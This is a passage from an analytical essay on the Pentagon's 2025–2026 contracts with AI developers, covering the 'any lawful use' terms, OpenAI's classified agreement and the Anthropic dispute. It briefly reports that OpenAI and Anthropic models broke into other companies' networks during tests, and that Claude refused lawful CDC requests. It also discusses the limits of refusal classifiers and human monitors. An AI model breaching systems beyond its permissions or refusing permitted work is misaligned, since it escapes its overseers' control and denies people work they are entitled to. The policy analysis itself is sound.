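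That comparison sets an exercise against a war, and new software against tools two decades older. It is good evidence that Maven beats what the military had before, but it can't show whether a government-owned platform would have done as well. The Pentagon also helped develop Maven rather than simply buying it off the shelf. Cukor's team organised the labelling of data, pushed rival companies to build prototypes and sent a specialist to Somalia to help operators make the early algorithms useful. Toh and Mullins themselves accept that buying commercial technology can save money when the government does it well. The Pentagon's stronger reason to buy was speed, but it could have got working software quickly and still insisted on owning the data connections and the right to move them to another supplier.

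## The Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI developers, 2025–2026

Claude reached Project Maven through Palantir, but the Pentagon also made agreements directly with the companies that build large language models. OpenAI received the first in June 2025. Anthropic, Google and xAI followed in July, and each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million. Officials gave few details and did not specify which missions the companies would support (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from The Intercept, a news site that sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of records, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described the records in September 2026.

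### What the Pentagon delegated in 2025

The four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", which covers nearly everything an armed force does. The planned uses included fighting, automated decisions, intelligence and logistics.

The companies described the work in milder terms than the Pentagon did. OpenAI spoke of health care for service members, purchasing data, and cyber defense, while the Pentagon's notice of the same award, reproduced in the contract database HigherGov, listed warfighting first. Anthropic said it would identify where AI could have the most impact, then build working prototypes on the Pentagon's data, according to Built In's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*. xAI offered models built for classified settings, with engineers and security-cleared staff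 to work alongside the customer, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts*.

A company that looks for the best military uses of its own product and then builds them helps to define the task as well as carry it out. Boeing had the same double role in Future Combat Systems. The AI agreements at first involved tiny sums by comparison. HigherGov lists the OpenAI agreement at just under $2 million, about 1 percent of its announced ceiling, though this is probably only what the Pentagon had committed so far. But the prototypes grew into the tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks, according to Biddle. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the Pentagon was using Anthropic's technology under the pilot programme to analyse imagery and other intelligence.

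All four agreements provide for the companies and the military to exchange information. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of data, told Biddle that the companies' engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

The companies also had to forecast the risks of their own future models. The stated reason was that they can see the technology's next advances coming and could help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise", according to an excerpt of Biddle's article reproduced by the AI Now Institute, a research group. The institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, calls this a conflict of interest and wants independent assessors instead. She also points out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other companies' networks during tests, which makes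 the two companies odd choices to advise on safeguards.

Khlaaf has a good point, but the Pentagon would be foolish not to ask the developers what they expect. Like the contractors' advice that the Bell Report discussed, a forecast from Anthropic or OpenAI is useful only if officials can test it against other evidence.

It is harder to establish what the Pentagon may inspect, partly because it used "other transaction" agreements, the flexible form that the Army first used with Boeing. Ordinary federal contracts include standard clauses that anyone can look up. Under an other transaction, each side has mostly the rights it negotiated, as Tillipman (2026), a procurement lawyer, explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. Redactions therefore hide more than they would in an ordinary contract, because readers cannot use standard clauses to work out what was removed.

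### "Any lawful use"

In June 2025 OpenAI announced that every Pentagon use of its models had to be consistent with the company's usage policies. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, reversed that arrangement for the whole industry. In a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), he ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July.

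Hegseth added that the Pentagon must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering both contractual and technical limits, so a developer that accepted the term would still not meet the requirement if its model refused lawful requests.

The order in Hegseth's memo serves Feaver's relational goal of keeping the real decisions with civilians, but other parts of the memo make it harder for civilians to find out whether the models work. Hegseth wanted soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed testing, certification and contracting rules among the "blockers" to eliminate, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of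 imperfect alignment".

*Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a legal commentary on the memo, warns that officials are gaining these powers to waive rules while retirements, buyouts and layoffs shrink the workforce that would have to use them sensibly. That lowers d, the chance of detection in the formula for shirking. Hegseth did address the other weakness, the credibility of punishment, by ordering programme managers to insist on open interfaces, which would let the Pentagon replace a company's component without its help.

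The rule may also spread beyond the Pentagon. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a contractor's own discretionary policies. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, so its demands on suppliers can become industry rules without a vote in Congress.

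### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon to work on classified networks on 27 February 2026, after only a few days of negotiation. Hours earlier, Hegseth had announced action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Before signing, OpenAI had told its staff that it shared Anthropic's limits, and Fortune reported that the Pentagon was willing to include OpenAI's versions of those limits in the contract.

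OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The company also published part of the contract, whose restrictions are narrower. The Pentagon may use the model for "all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". The ban on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those for which the same authorities already require a human's approval. If the Pentagon changed its policy to require less human control, these restrictions could loosen too.

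OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. In the published text, only the reference to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, dated 25 January 2023, clearly specifies a version. The others are general, such as "Department policy" and "applicable DoD directives". Tillipman notes that without the full agreement, outsiders cannot assess how this freeze would work.

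OpenAI's first contract wording on surveillance barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left unclear what monitoring would count as constrained. After the employees' open letter in support of Anthropic's limits and a boycott of ChatGPT by some users, Altman announced new wording on 2 March. Under it, the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including deliberate tracking with commercially bought personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, but the two clauses OpenAI published do not include that promise.

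The addition about purchased data is an improvement, because a government can learn a great deal about people by buying records that it would need a warrant to seize. The word "intentionally" weakens it, however. If an analyst asks the model to map a foreign group's contacts, the answer might include a list of Americans. Tillipman thinks the two sides could argue over whether the clause covers such a by-product, since the published text does not define domestic surveillance. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* asks which forms of mass domestic surveillance OpenAI believes the law already permits. OpenAI says the Pentagon regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it.

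### Filters and cleared staff

OpenAI relies less on these clauses than on its control of the model. It runs the system on cloud servers, not on drones or other devices in the field. It keeps what it calls a "safety stack", which includes classifiers that can flag forbidden requests and answers, and it decides when to update those classifiers. Its engineers with security clearances help the military use the system, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI says this lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines.

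In the usual theory, set out by Feaver, civilians monitor their agent, but here the agent also monitors the people who hired it. Without an arrangement like this, a company's limits on classified work would depend on trust. An unnamed source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) called oversight after deployment part of "the whole game".

The safeguards differ in what they can catch. A classifier acts immediately on every request, so unlike a lawyer, it could stop a forbidden use before any harm happens. But it has access only to the request, and a request to compare two lists of phone numbers looks much the same whether the owners live in Yemen or Ohio. A cleared engineer who knows the project might notice the difference, but could watch only a small share of the traffic. The engineer is also there to make the system useful to the officers in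 the room. If those officers ignored a complaint, the engineer could raise it elsewhere in the company or the Pentagon, but could not lawfully take classified details to a newspaper.

OpenAI also argues that cloud hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those need a model on the weapon itself. The argument is fair for a drone that must keep flying when the enemy jams its radio link. It is weaker for the work before a strike, because a model on a distant server can pick out and rank targets for a weapon that other software steers.

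Hegseth's memo makes the status of the safety stack uncertain. If a filter blocks a lawful request, OpenAI can say that the Pentagon agreed to give it full discretion over the filters, and the Pentagon can say that OpenAI agreed to all lawful purposes. Tillipman considers the conflict unresolved but thinks the memo shows how the Pentagon would settle it. Altman's remarks to employees suggest that the filters will last only as long as the Pentagon tolerates them. He said that employees "do not get to make operational decisions" and that he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

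### The model that would rarely refuse

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement that requires the company, among other things, to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The agreement defines these as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI says it never agreed to this. It says the text was an early Pentagon draft and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. The Intercept has some reason for doubt. It had asked only for final documents, nothing it received was marked as a draft, and both sides had signed a paper on 6 February agreeing to an update with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted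 OpenAI, and eventually said that the document was not final. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's because it covers only "active" contracts. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI in a separate copyright case.

Nobody disputes that the Pentagon made the request. In the version OpenAI signed on 27 February, the Mission Models section has the same heading, but the Pentagon has redacted everything under it. OpenAI says it does not supply "guardrails off" models, but the redaction prevents outsiders from checking this against the contract.

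The Pentagon had an ordinary reason to want a model that rarely refuses requests. The public version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes, and a targeting staff could not use a tool that did this. Refusal rate is also one of the few qualities of a model that a buyer without much expertise can measure, by sending it a thousand requests and counting the refusals. But this measure is cruder than the "any lawful use" standard. Unless the testers separate lawful requests from unlawful ones, a model that complies with both can pass, whereas soldiers are legally expected to refuse plainly illegal orders.

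### Google, xAI and the rest

Less is public about the other agreements. *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (Axios, 2026) reports that xAI accepted "all lawful purposes" for classified work in February and that the Pentagon was demanding the same of Google. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced classified agreements with companies including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *AI vs the Pentagon* (2026), a running news report, cites an article in The Information suggesting that Google had accepted a "lawful" use term much like those of OpenAI and xAI. Unlike OpenAI, neither Google nor xAI has published its contract language, and The Intercept is still waiting for the government to release the classified-network documents.

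The table compares the deals. The last column concerns a breach by the Pentagon, meaning a use that the agreement forbids.

| Agreement | Permitted uses | Who interprets the limits | Who can see the use | Developer's remedy for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Prototypes, within OpenAI's usage policies | OpenAI, by its own account | Not public | Not public |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Prototypes; Anthropic says surveillance of Americans en masse and fully autonomous weapons were never included | Disputed from January 2026 | Not public; Claude also reached users through Palantir | Not public |
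| OpenAI, February 2026, revised in March | All lawful purposes, with limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions | The Pentagon first, though OpenAI controls its filters | The Pentagon, and OpenAI through its classifiers and cleared staff | Ending the contract |
| xAI, February 2026 | All lawful purposes | The Pentagon first, since the law is the only known limit | Not public; xAI offered cleared engineers in 2025 | Not public |
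| Google, spring 2026 | Lawful uses, according to press reports | Probably the Pentagon | Not public | Not public |

Between the first row and the third, OpenAI went from setting the limits to policing limits that the Pentagon interprets.

Competition between the companies weakens the limits that any one developer sets on military use of its models. Emil Michael told reporters that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models, and users of Maven had both ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). With several suppliers available, an officer whose request one model blocks may be able to send it to another, so a developer's limits do more to keep that developer out of uses it objects to than to protect the public from them. Altman predicted to staff that some competitor,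 probably xAI, would in effect say "We'll do whatever you want".

### Whether contracts can carry the policy

Tillipman thinks the United States has drifted into "regulation by contract", in which private agreements settle questions about surveillance and lethal force that a legislature should settle in public. A contract binds only those who sign it, and they can rewrite it whenever they like. OpenAI's surveillance terms changed over a weekend because of a boycott and a staff letter, and the public learned of the change from the chief executive's social media account. Even if the new wording is better, this is a strange way to set limits on military surveillance.

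Tillipman's other main objection concerns remedies. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and seek money later. Under an other transaction, it has whatever dispute procedure it negotiated. OpenAI's stated remedy is to end the contract, but that would not undo a use that had already happened, and OpenAI may not be able to end it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic had told commanders to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement.

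Contract terms can also fail to carry over when a developer's model is built into another firm's product, as Claude was in Palantir's. The agreement between those two firms may then govern how the model is used in the field. Tillipman adds, in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), that the most common route for buying AI treats it as ordinary commercial software, sold on commercial terms. Two offices could therefore hold quite different rights over the same model.

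The best reply comes from people who want governments to use procurement more. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) argues that a legal review determines whether a military may use a weapon that already exists, while a purchase contract can shape its design. Before anyone writes the code, a buyer can demand that a system keep records, show its uncertainty or pass a given test. A statute could hardly specify such requirements for every product. The institute accepts that companies also need rules of their own.

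The government can also leave a contract more easily than it can change a statute. A Lawfare essay on Congress's role argues that a future president should be able to drop xAI if it refused to support civil rights enforcement. Elections are supposed to change what the government buys and from whom, and a president would have less room to make those changes if a supplier's terms were written into law. Tillipman herself grants that filters may prevent a forbidden use when contract terms cannot, and OpenAI got its filters through negotiation.

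The two sides are mostly discussing different uses of a contract. Procurement works well for requirements the buyer places on the seller, because the buyer wants them enforced and can withhold payment. It is poorly suited to limits on the buyer, because the Pentagon interprets those limits, acts on its interpretation and controls most of the evidence, while the seller's strongest response is to give up a customer it would like to keep. Congress or a court has to be able to enforce any rule meant to restrain the executive, because neither is a party to the contract.

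Even requirements on the seller take effort to enforce. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued template clauses to carry out a fifteen-month-old presidential order that AI models be truthful and free of ideological bias (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The guidance directs officials to get enough information from the contractor to judge whether a model complies, but states that the amount available will depend on how close the contractor is to the original developer. When the Pentagon uses a model through Palantir, the contractor is one company removed from the developer.

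## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's limits on military use predated the Pentagon's objection to them. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic released Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial policy and, by January 2026, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while those bans were in force.

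In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

### The reasons for the two limits

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave a different kind of reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger both troops and civilians. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and he supported the partly autonomous ones in use in Ukraine. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making the models more reliable.

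Amodei objected that the law lets the government buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and can do this for the whole population. In the negotiations, Anthropic also raised the concern that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected only Americans, and Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work.

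Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, replied that the Pentagon had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. But Parnell was talking about illegal surveillance, while Amodei was worried about the legal purchase of data, so a limit on surveillance could still have restricted the Pentagon. Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, saw little wrong with such purchases. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale.

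Michael was also more open than Parnell about wanting autonomy. Golden Dome, a planned missile shield based partly in space, would have about 90 seconds to hit an incoming missile, and he said it could not work if a person had to do the aiming.

### The negotiations

Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025. By his account, Anthropic's terms contained 25 pages of restrictions, including a ban on planning missile or bomb strikes. He blamed the Biden officials who signed the first deals, although the Pentagon made its July 2025 agreement with Anthropic under Trump.

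Michael then put scenarios to the company one at a time. In one, hundreds of drones attack a sleeping base at night, and only an AI-guided laser can stop them. Anthropic agreed to an exception. Michael concluded that he could not predict every exception a department of three million people would need, and that only a general permission would work.

Accounts differ on the best-known scenario. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that in early December Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. In *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington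 Post report carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, a defense official describes an intercontinental missile and dates the meeting to January. Michael later said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception.

Anthropic called the story "patently false" and said every contract draft it had proposed would have allowed missile defense. Michael said 20 people in the room could confirm his version.

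Both sides could be partly right. Michael says Anthropic was amenable on Golden Dome, so missile defense was probably not the obstacle. Amodei could have offered that exception and still told the Pentagon to call about unlisted cases. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's later lawsuit, found no evidence that the company had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

A second dispute followed the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Palantir's software supported the raid, and an Anthropic executive later asked someone at Palantir about Claude's role. Michael calls this the "trigger point". He says Anthropic was seeking classified information and had implied that it might withdraw its software, or add a guardrail, if it disapproved of an operation. Anthropic says it raised only routine technical matters.

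The court record does not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's performance or about the ethics of the raid. Michael named nothing that Anthropic had done to stop such use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the sanctions that he had no objection to it. The Pentagon had reason to be nervous because it had only one model cleared for classified work, but the executive's question is weak evidence that Anthropic meant to interfere.

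Politics probably made agreement harder. According to the Post report, Amodei had compared the administration's chip export policy toward China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Steven Feldstein, who studies military AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Post that the dispute was "as much of a political fight as a military use issue".

### The ultimatum and the refusal

According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth told Amodei at a meeting on 24 February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. The government does not dispute her account. *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* (Klepper, O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) cites a source who described the meeting as cordial,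 but a senior official in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* called it "not warm and fuzzy at all".

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened otherwise to designate the company a supply chain risk, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called these threats contradictory because the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Another official had told Axios that "the problem for these guys is they are that good" when explaining why the Pentagon was still talking to the company.

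The Pentagon then sent what it called its best and final offer. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the new wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. He said the Pentagon was entitled to choose other contractors. He promised to help it switch and to keep Claude available on the terms Anthropic had proposed for as long as necessary. Michael called him a liar with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military personally. More than an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation at about the time the deadline expired.

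### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon's best argument rests on civilian control. If a supplier can forbid a use that the law permits, its policy overrides a choice that the law left to officials who answer to voters. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official quoted in *Anthropic and the DoW*, added that a company's terms "can change and are subject to interpretation", so officials could never be sure what they had bought. Michael's trouble with exceptions is a practical example of the same problem. Wildeford, who opposed the Pentagon's conduct, calls the principle "entirely defensible" and fundamental to civilian control.

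Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, drew a comparison in The Washington Times (2026) with Ford, which built B-24 bombers in the Second World War without asking to review target lists. He accepts that AI in warfare needs a real debate, but wants it held in Congress, in the executive branch and in public rather than in corporate compliance offices.

The comparison would be closer if the government had asked Ford to supply a bomber for a job that Ford thought the bomber could not do safely. Lewin also claimed that a company could switch the system off at any moment, which turned out to be wrong. Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported from a court filing, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary in Lin's court. The company's leverage came from being able to withhold the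 next model.

The Pentagon also spoke for the executive but not for Congress, the other principal. On the day of the deadline, Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that the reported ultimatum sidestepped Congress's oversight role and was a "dangerous precedent" (Whitesides 2026). The appeal to accountable officials would be stronger if Congress had considered and approved these uses.

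### The case for Anthropic

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He claimed a narrower right for Anthropic to decline to supply its product for jobs that the product would do badly or that the law had not caught up with, while leaving the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere.

On weapons, that claim rests on expertise. Amodei wrote to Michael on 15 January that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's knowledge of operations. Nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI supported him in a court brief, writing that the best available systems cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting (summarised in Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon*). Their support is more persuasive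 because they work for Anthropic's competitors.

But expertise about a product justifies a warning more easily than a ban. A drug company warns against uses it has not tested, and American doctors may still prescribe the drug for those uses. Officers who have heard the warning might reasonably prefer an unreliable defense against a drone swarm to none, and Anthropic conceded as much in its exceptions. Anthropic can still reply that nobody has to sell a product for a use they expect to kill the wrong people.

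The surveillance limit relies less on technical knowledge. Anthropic's engineers know what a model can do with purchased records, but whether the government should be allowed to do it is a political question. Tech Policy Press argued that a company opposed to domestic surveillance is following longstanding democratic guardrails rather than inventing its own principle. That argument holds for searches that need a warrant, but it is weaker for purchases that Congress has left legal, which were Amodei's main example. For those purchases, Anthropic was applying a rule it thought Congress should have made.

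A company can decline to take part in a policy without having authority over the law, provided the government can find another supplier. But in February 2026 the Pentagon was only beginning to line up alternatives to Claude for classified work, so refusing to supply the product came close to blocking the policy.

### Shirking, advice or a commercial choice

A firm that states its limits before signing is not shirking, but Anthropic already had a contract and the Pentagon already depended on Claude. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, bases his objection on this. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it may not become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

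Anthropic wasn't shirking when it refused the Pentagon's terms, because it was keeping to the existing bargain. A firm that waits until its customer depends on it can demand almost anything, but Anthropic set its two bans before the Pentagon depended on it, and the Pentagon asked to change the terms. Anthropic also offered to keep supplying Claude during a transition, which gave up most of the leverage it had gained from that dependence.

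Amodei's January email looks more like the private advice that officers owe civilians than his later public statement does. An officer whose advice is rejected must obey or leave, and a general who published such a statement to resist a decision would be shirking, as the Joint Chiefs were in 1993. Pentagon officials seem to have judged Amodei by a similar standard. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*, his post infuriated them because they thought he was playing to his own staff and to engineers at rival companies, and they felt he should have left quietly.

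Companies have never accepted that rule, and silence would have done harm in this case, because most of the Pentagon's terms with AI developers are secret. The dispute alerted Congress, though Anthropic had its own reasons for going public. Schneier on Security's *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) suggests that a reputation as the moral AI provider may well be worth more to the company than the lost contracts. Amodei may still have meant what he said, but for the theory his sincerity matters less than the company's outside option, which made the refusal affordable. At least on weapons, the refusal was a commercial choice accompanied by expert advice.

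### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

According to the court, Anthropic restrains the commercial version of Claude by training it to follow human values and intentions, running safeguards that detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. Nolan reported that Anthropic applied its two military limits both in the contract and through safeguards built into the model, but the court found that the limits were purely contractual. Claude Gov only records risk scores for requests, Anthropic cannot see those scores, and the software cannot block anything.

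Michael attacked Claude's "constitution", the document of values that Anthropic trains its models to follow, as an attempt to impose corporate laws on Americans. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) notes that the constitution does not govern military deployments, as Anthropic acknowledged.

In either version of the missile story, therefore, a telephone call could not have decided whether Claude helped to shoot down the missile. An officer could have used Claude without permission, and lawyers could have argued about a breach of contract afterwards. If Claude had been trained to refuse the task, calling Anthropic would not have helped, because the company cannot alter a deployed model and would have had to train a replacement.

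People can break a contractual limit in an emergency and answer for it later, but limits trained into a model remove that choice, as coded locks on nuclear weapons do. A model applying trained limits, like OpenAI's classifiers, also has little information beyond the request itself, whereas a contract can name an agency whose requests are allowed. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners found a way to allow them.

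Trained limits are also harder to inspect than contractual ones. Both parties can read a contract and ask a court to interpret it, but even the developer learns how a trained limit behaves mainly by testing it. WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported that government lawyers at a July hearing called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware. The lawyers meant this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but it applies equally to a developer that has accepted "all lawful uses".

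Whether a trained limit counts as shirking therefore depends on whether the developer disclosed it before the sale. But a disclosed limit can still be hard to remove. Understanding AI warned that retraining Claude under government compulsion could go wrong in unpredictable ways and might produce a model months behind the best commercial ones. Even if Hegseth had won under the Defense Production Act, he could have ended up with a worse product.

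### A soldier's duty and a firm's

The "all lawful uses" standard resembles the rule for soldiers, who must carry out even foolish orders if they are lawful. Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* (2026) connected the ultimatum to Hegseth's wider feud with people who object to illegal orders. Anthropic's refusal went further than a soldier's could because it covered lawful uses. An officer who thinks the law on buying personal data is out of date may tell his superiors so, but he must still obey.

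A soldier owes obedience to lawful orders because he has sworn an oath, and because an armed force that picks which orders to follow can overthrow or paralyse a government. A software company that declines a sale leaves the government without a product. That can be dangerous in wartime, but the danger is different, and the government can reduce it by keeping a second supplier.

AFPI thinks that when the government depends on a company, the company owes it a duty. Its chief legal affairs officer, Leigh Ann O'Neill (2026), argues in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that a company which sells itself as indispensable to the country's future cannot decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself. She says operational control cannot rest on a "private permission structure". The problem with this argument is that the government could create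 obligations for a company just by relying on it, whatever the contract said. If developers ought to have something like a soldier's duty, Congress can impose it by statute and decide what the companies get in return. The Defense Production Act may already allow part of this, but the experts the Post consulted disagreed about whether it applied.

### How officers and commentators divided

Most of the former officers who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic, though mainly in opposing its punishment. Twenty-two former senior military officials, by Newsday's count, filed a brief supporting the company in March. The group included former secretaries of the armed services, who were themselves civilian appointees. The group objected to the "misuse of powerful national security authorities by civilian political leadership" as retribution, and warned that it would damage the partnerships that equip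 the troops. Feaver's model overlooks this kind of abuse by the principal. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and others argued similarly in an open letter that the designation exists to keep out foreign adversaries, according to Gizmodo.

Scott Rutter, a retired Army lieutenant colonel who commanded a battalion in the invasion of Iraq, criticizes the company much more harshly in *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He accepts that its concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance are legitimate, but calls its position "risk management dressed as moral philosophy". He points out that Anthropic supplied AI for the bombing of Iran, and that it predicts mass unemployment from technology it sells as fast as it can. The charge of inconsistency somewhat weakens Anthropic's moral standing, but has no bearing on whether its claim about reliability is true. Rutter doesn't want the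 Pentagon to dictate terms either, and proposes that an independent panel of industry, military, legal and congressional members set binding rules.

AFPI gave the government its clearest support, and says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the related appeal in Washington. AFPI considers a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology an operational risk, even if the supplier never intends sabotage.

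Some defense specialists blamed both sides or favored a milder response. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw policy on AI weapons in the Biden administration, told the Post that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic to be a reliable vendor and that Anthropic feared misuse of its technology. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, thought the Pentagon should have cancelled the contract and taken no further action.

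## The supply chain risk designation and the courts

The Pentagon could have responded to Anthropic's refusal by ending the contract, and everyone in the lawsuits that followed agreed that it was free to buy AI elsewhere. In Feaver's terms, ending the contract would have been a dismissal, which hurts a firm with other customers much less than it hurts a general. The government went further and tried to extend the penalty to the rest of the company's business.

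### Threats and sanctions

Hegseth's ultimatum threatened Anthropic with two penalties, the Defense Production Act and a supply chain risk designation. He never used the Act. The designation came with a threat to cut Anthropic off from the Pentagon, its partners and every other agency.

The sanctions began with social media posts on 27 February. Trump ordered an end to the use of Claude and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the six-month phase-out. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that nobody doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", but told the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

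Agencies obeyed quickly. According to the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, had its teams pause work that used Claude.

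Hegseth then formalized the designation in two letters dated 3 March, each citing a different statute. A few days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and told officials to write the ban into defense contracts.

| Measure | Whom it reached | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act order | Anthropic, which would have had to supply Claude without limits | Threatened, never used |
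| Trump's order to agencies | The whole federal government | Blocked by the California court |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Every company that does business with the military | Blocked by the California court |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Suppliers of the Pentagon's national security systems | Struck down by the California court |
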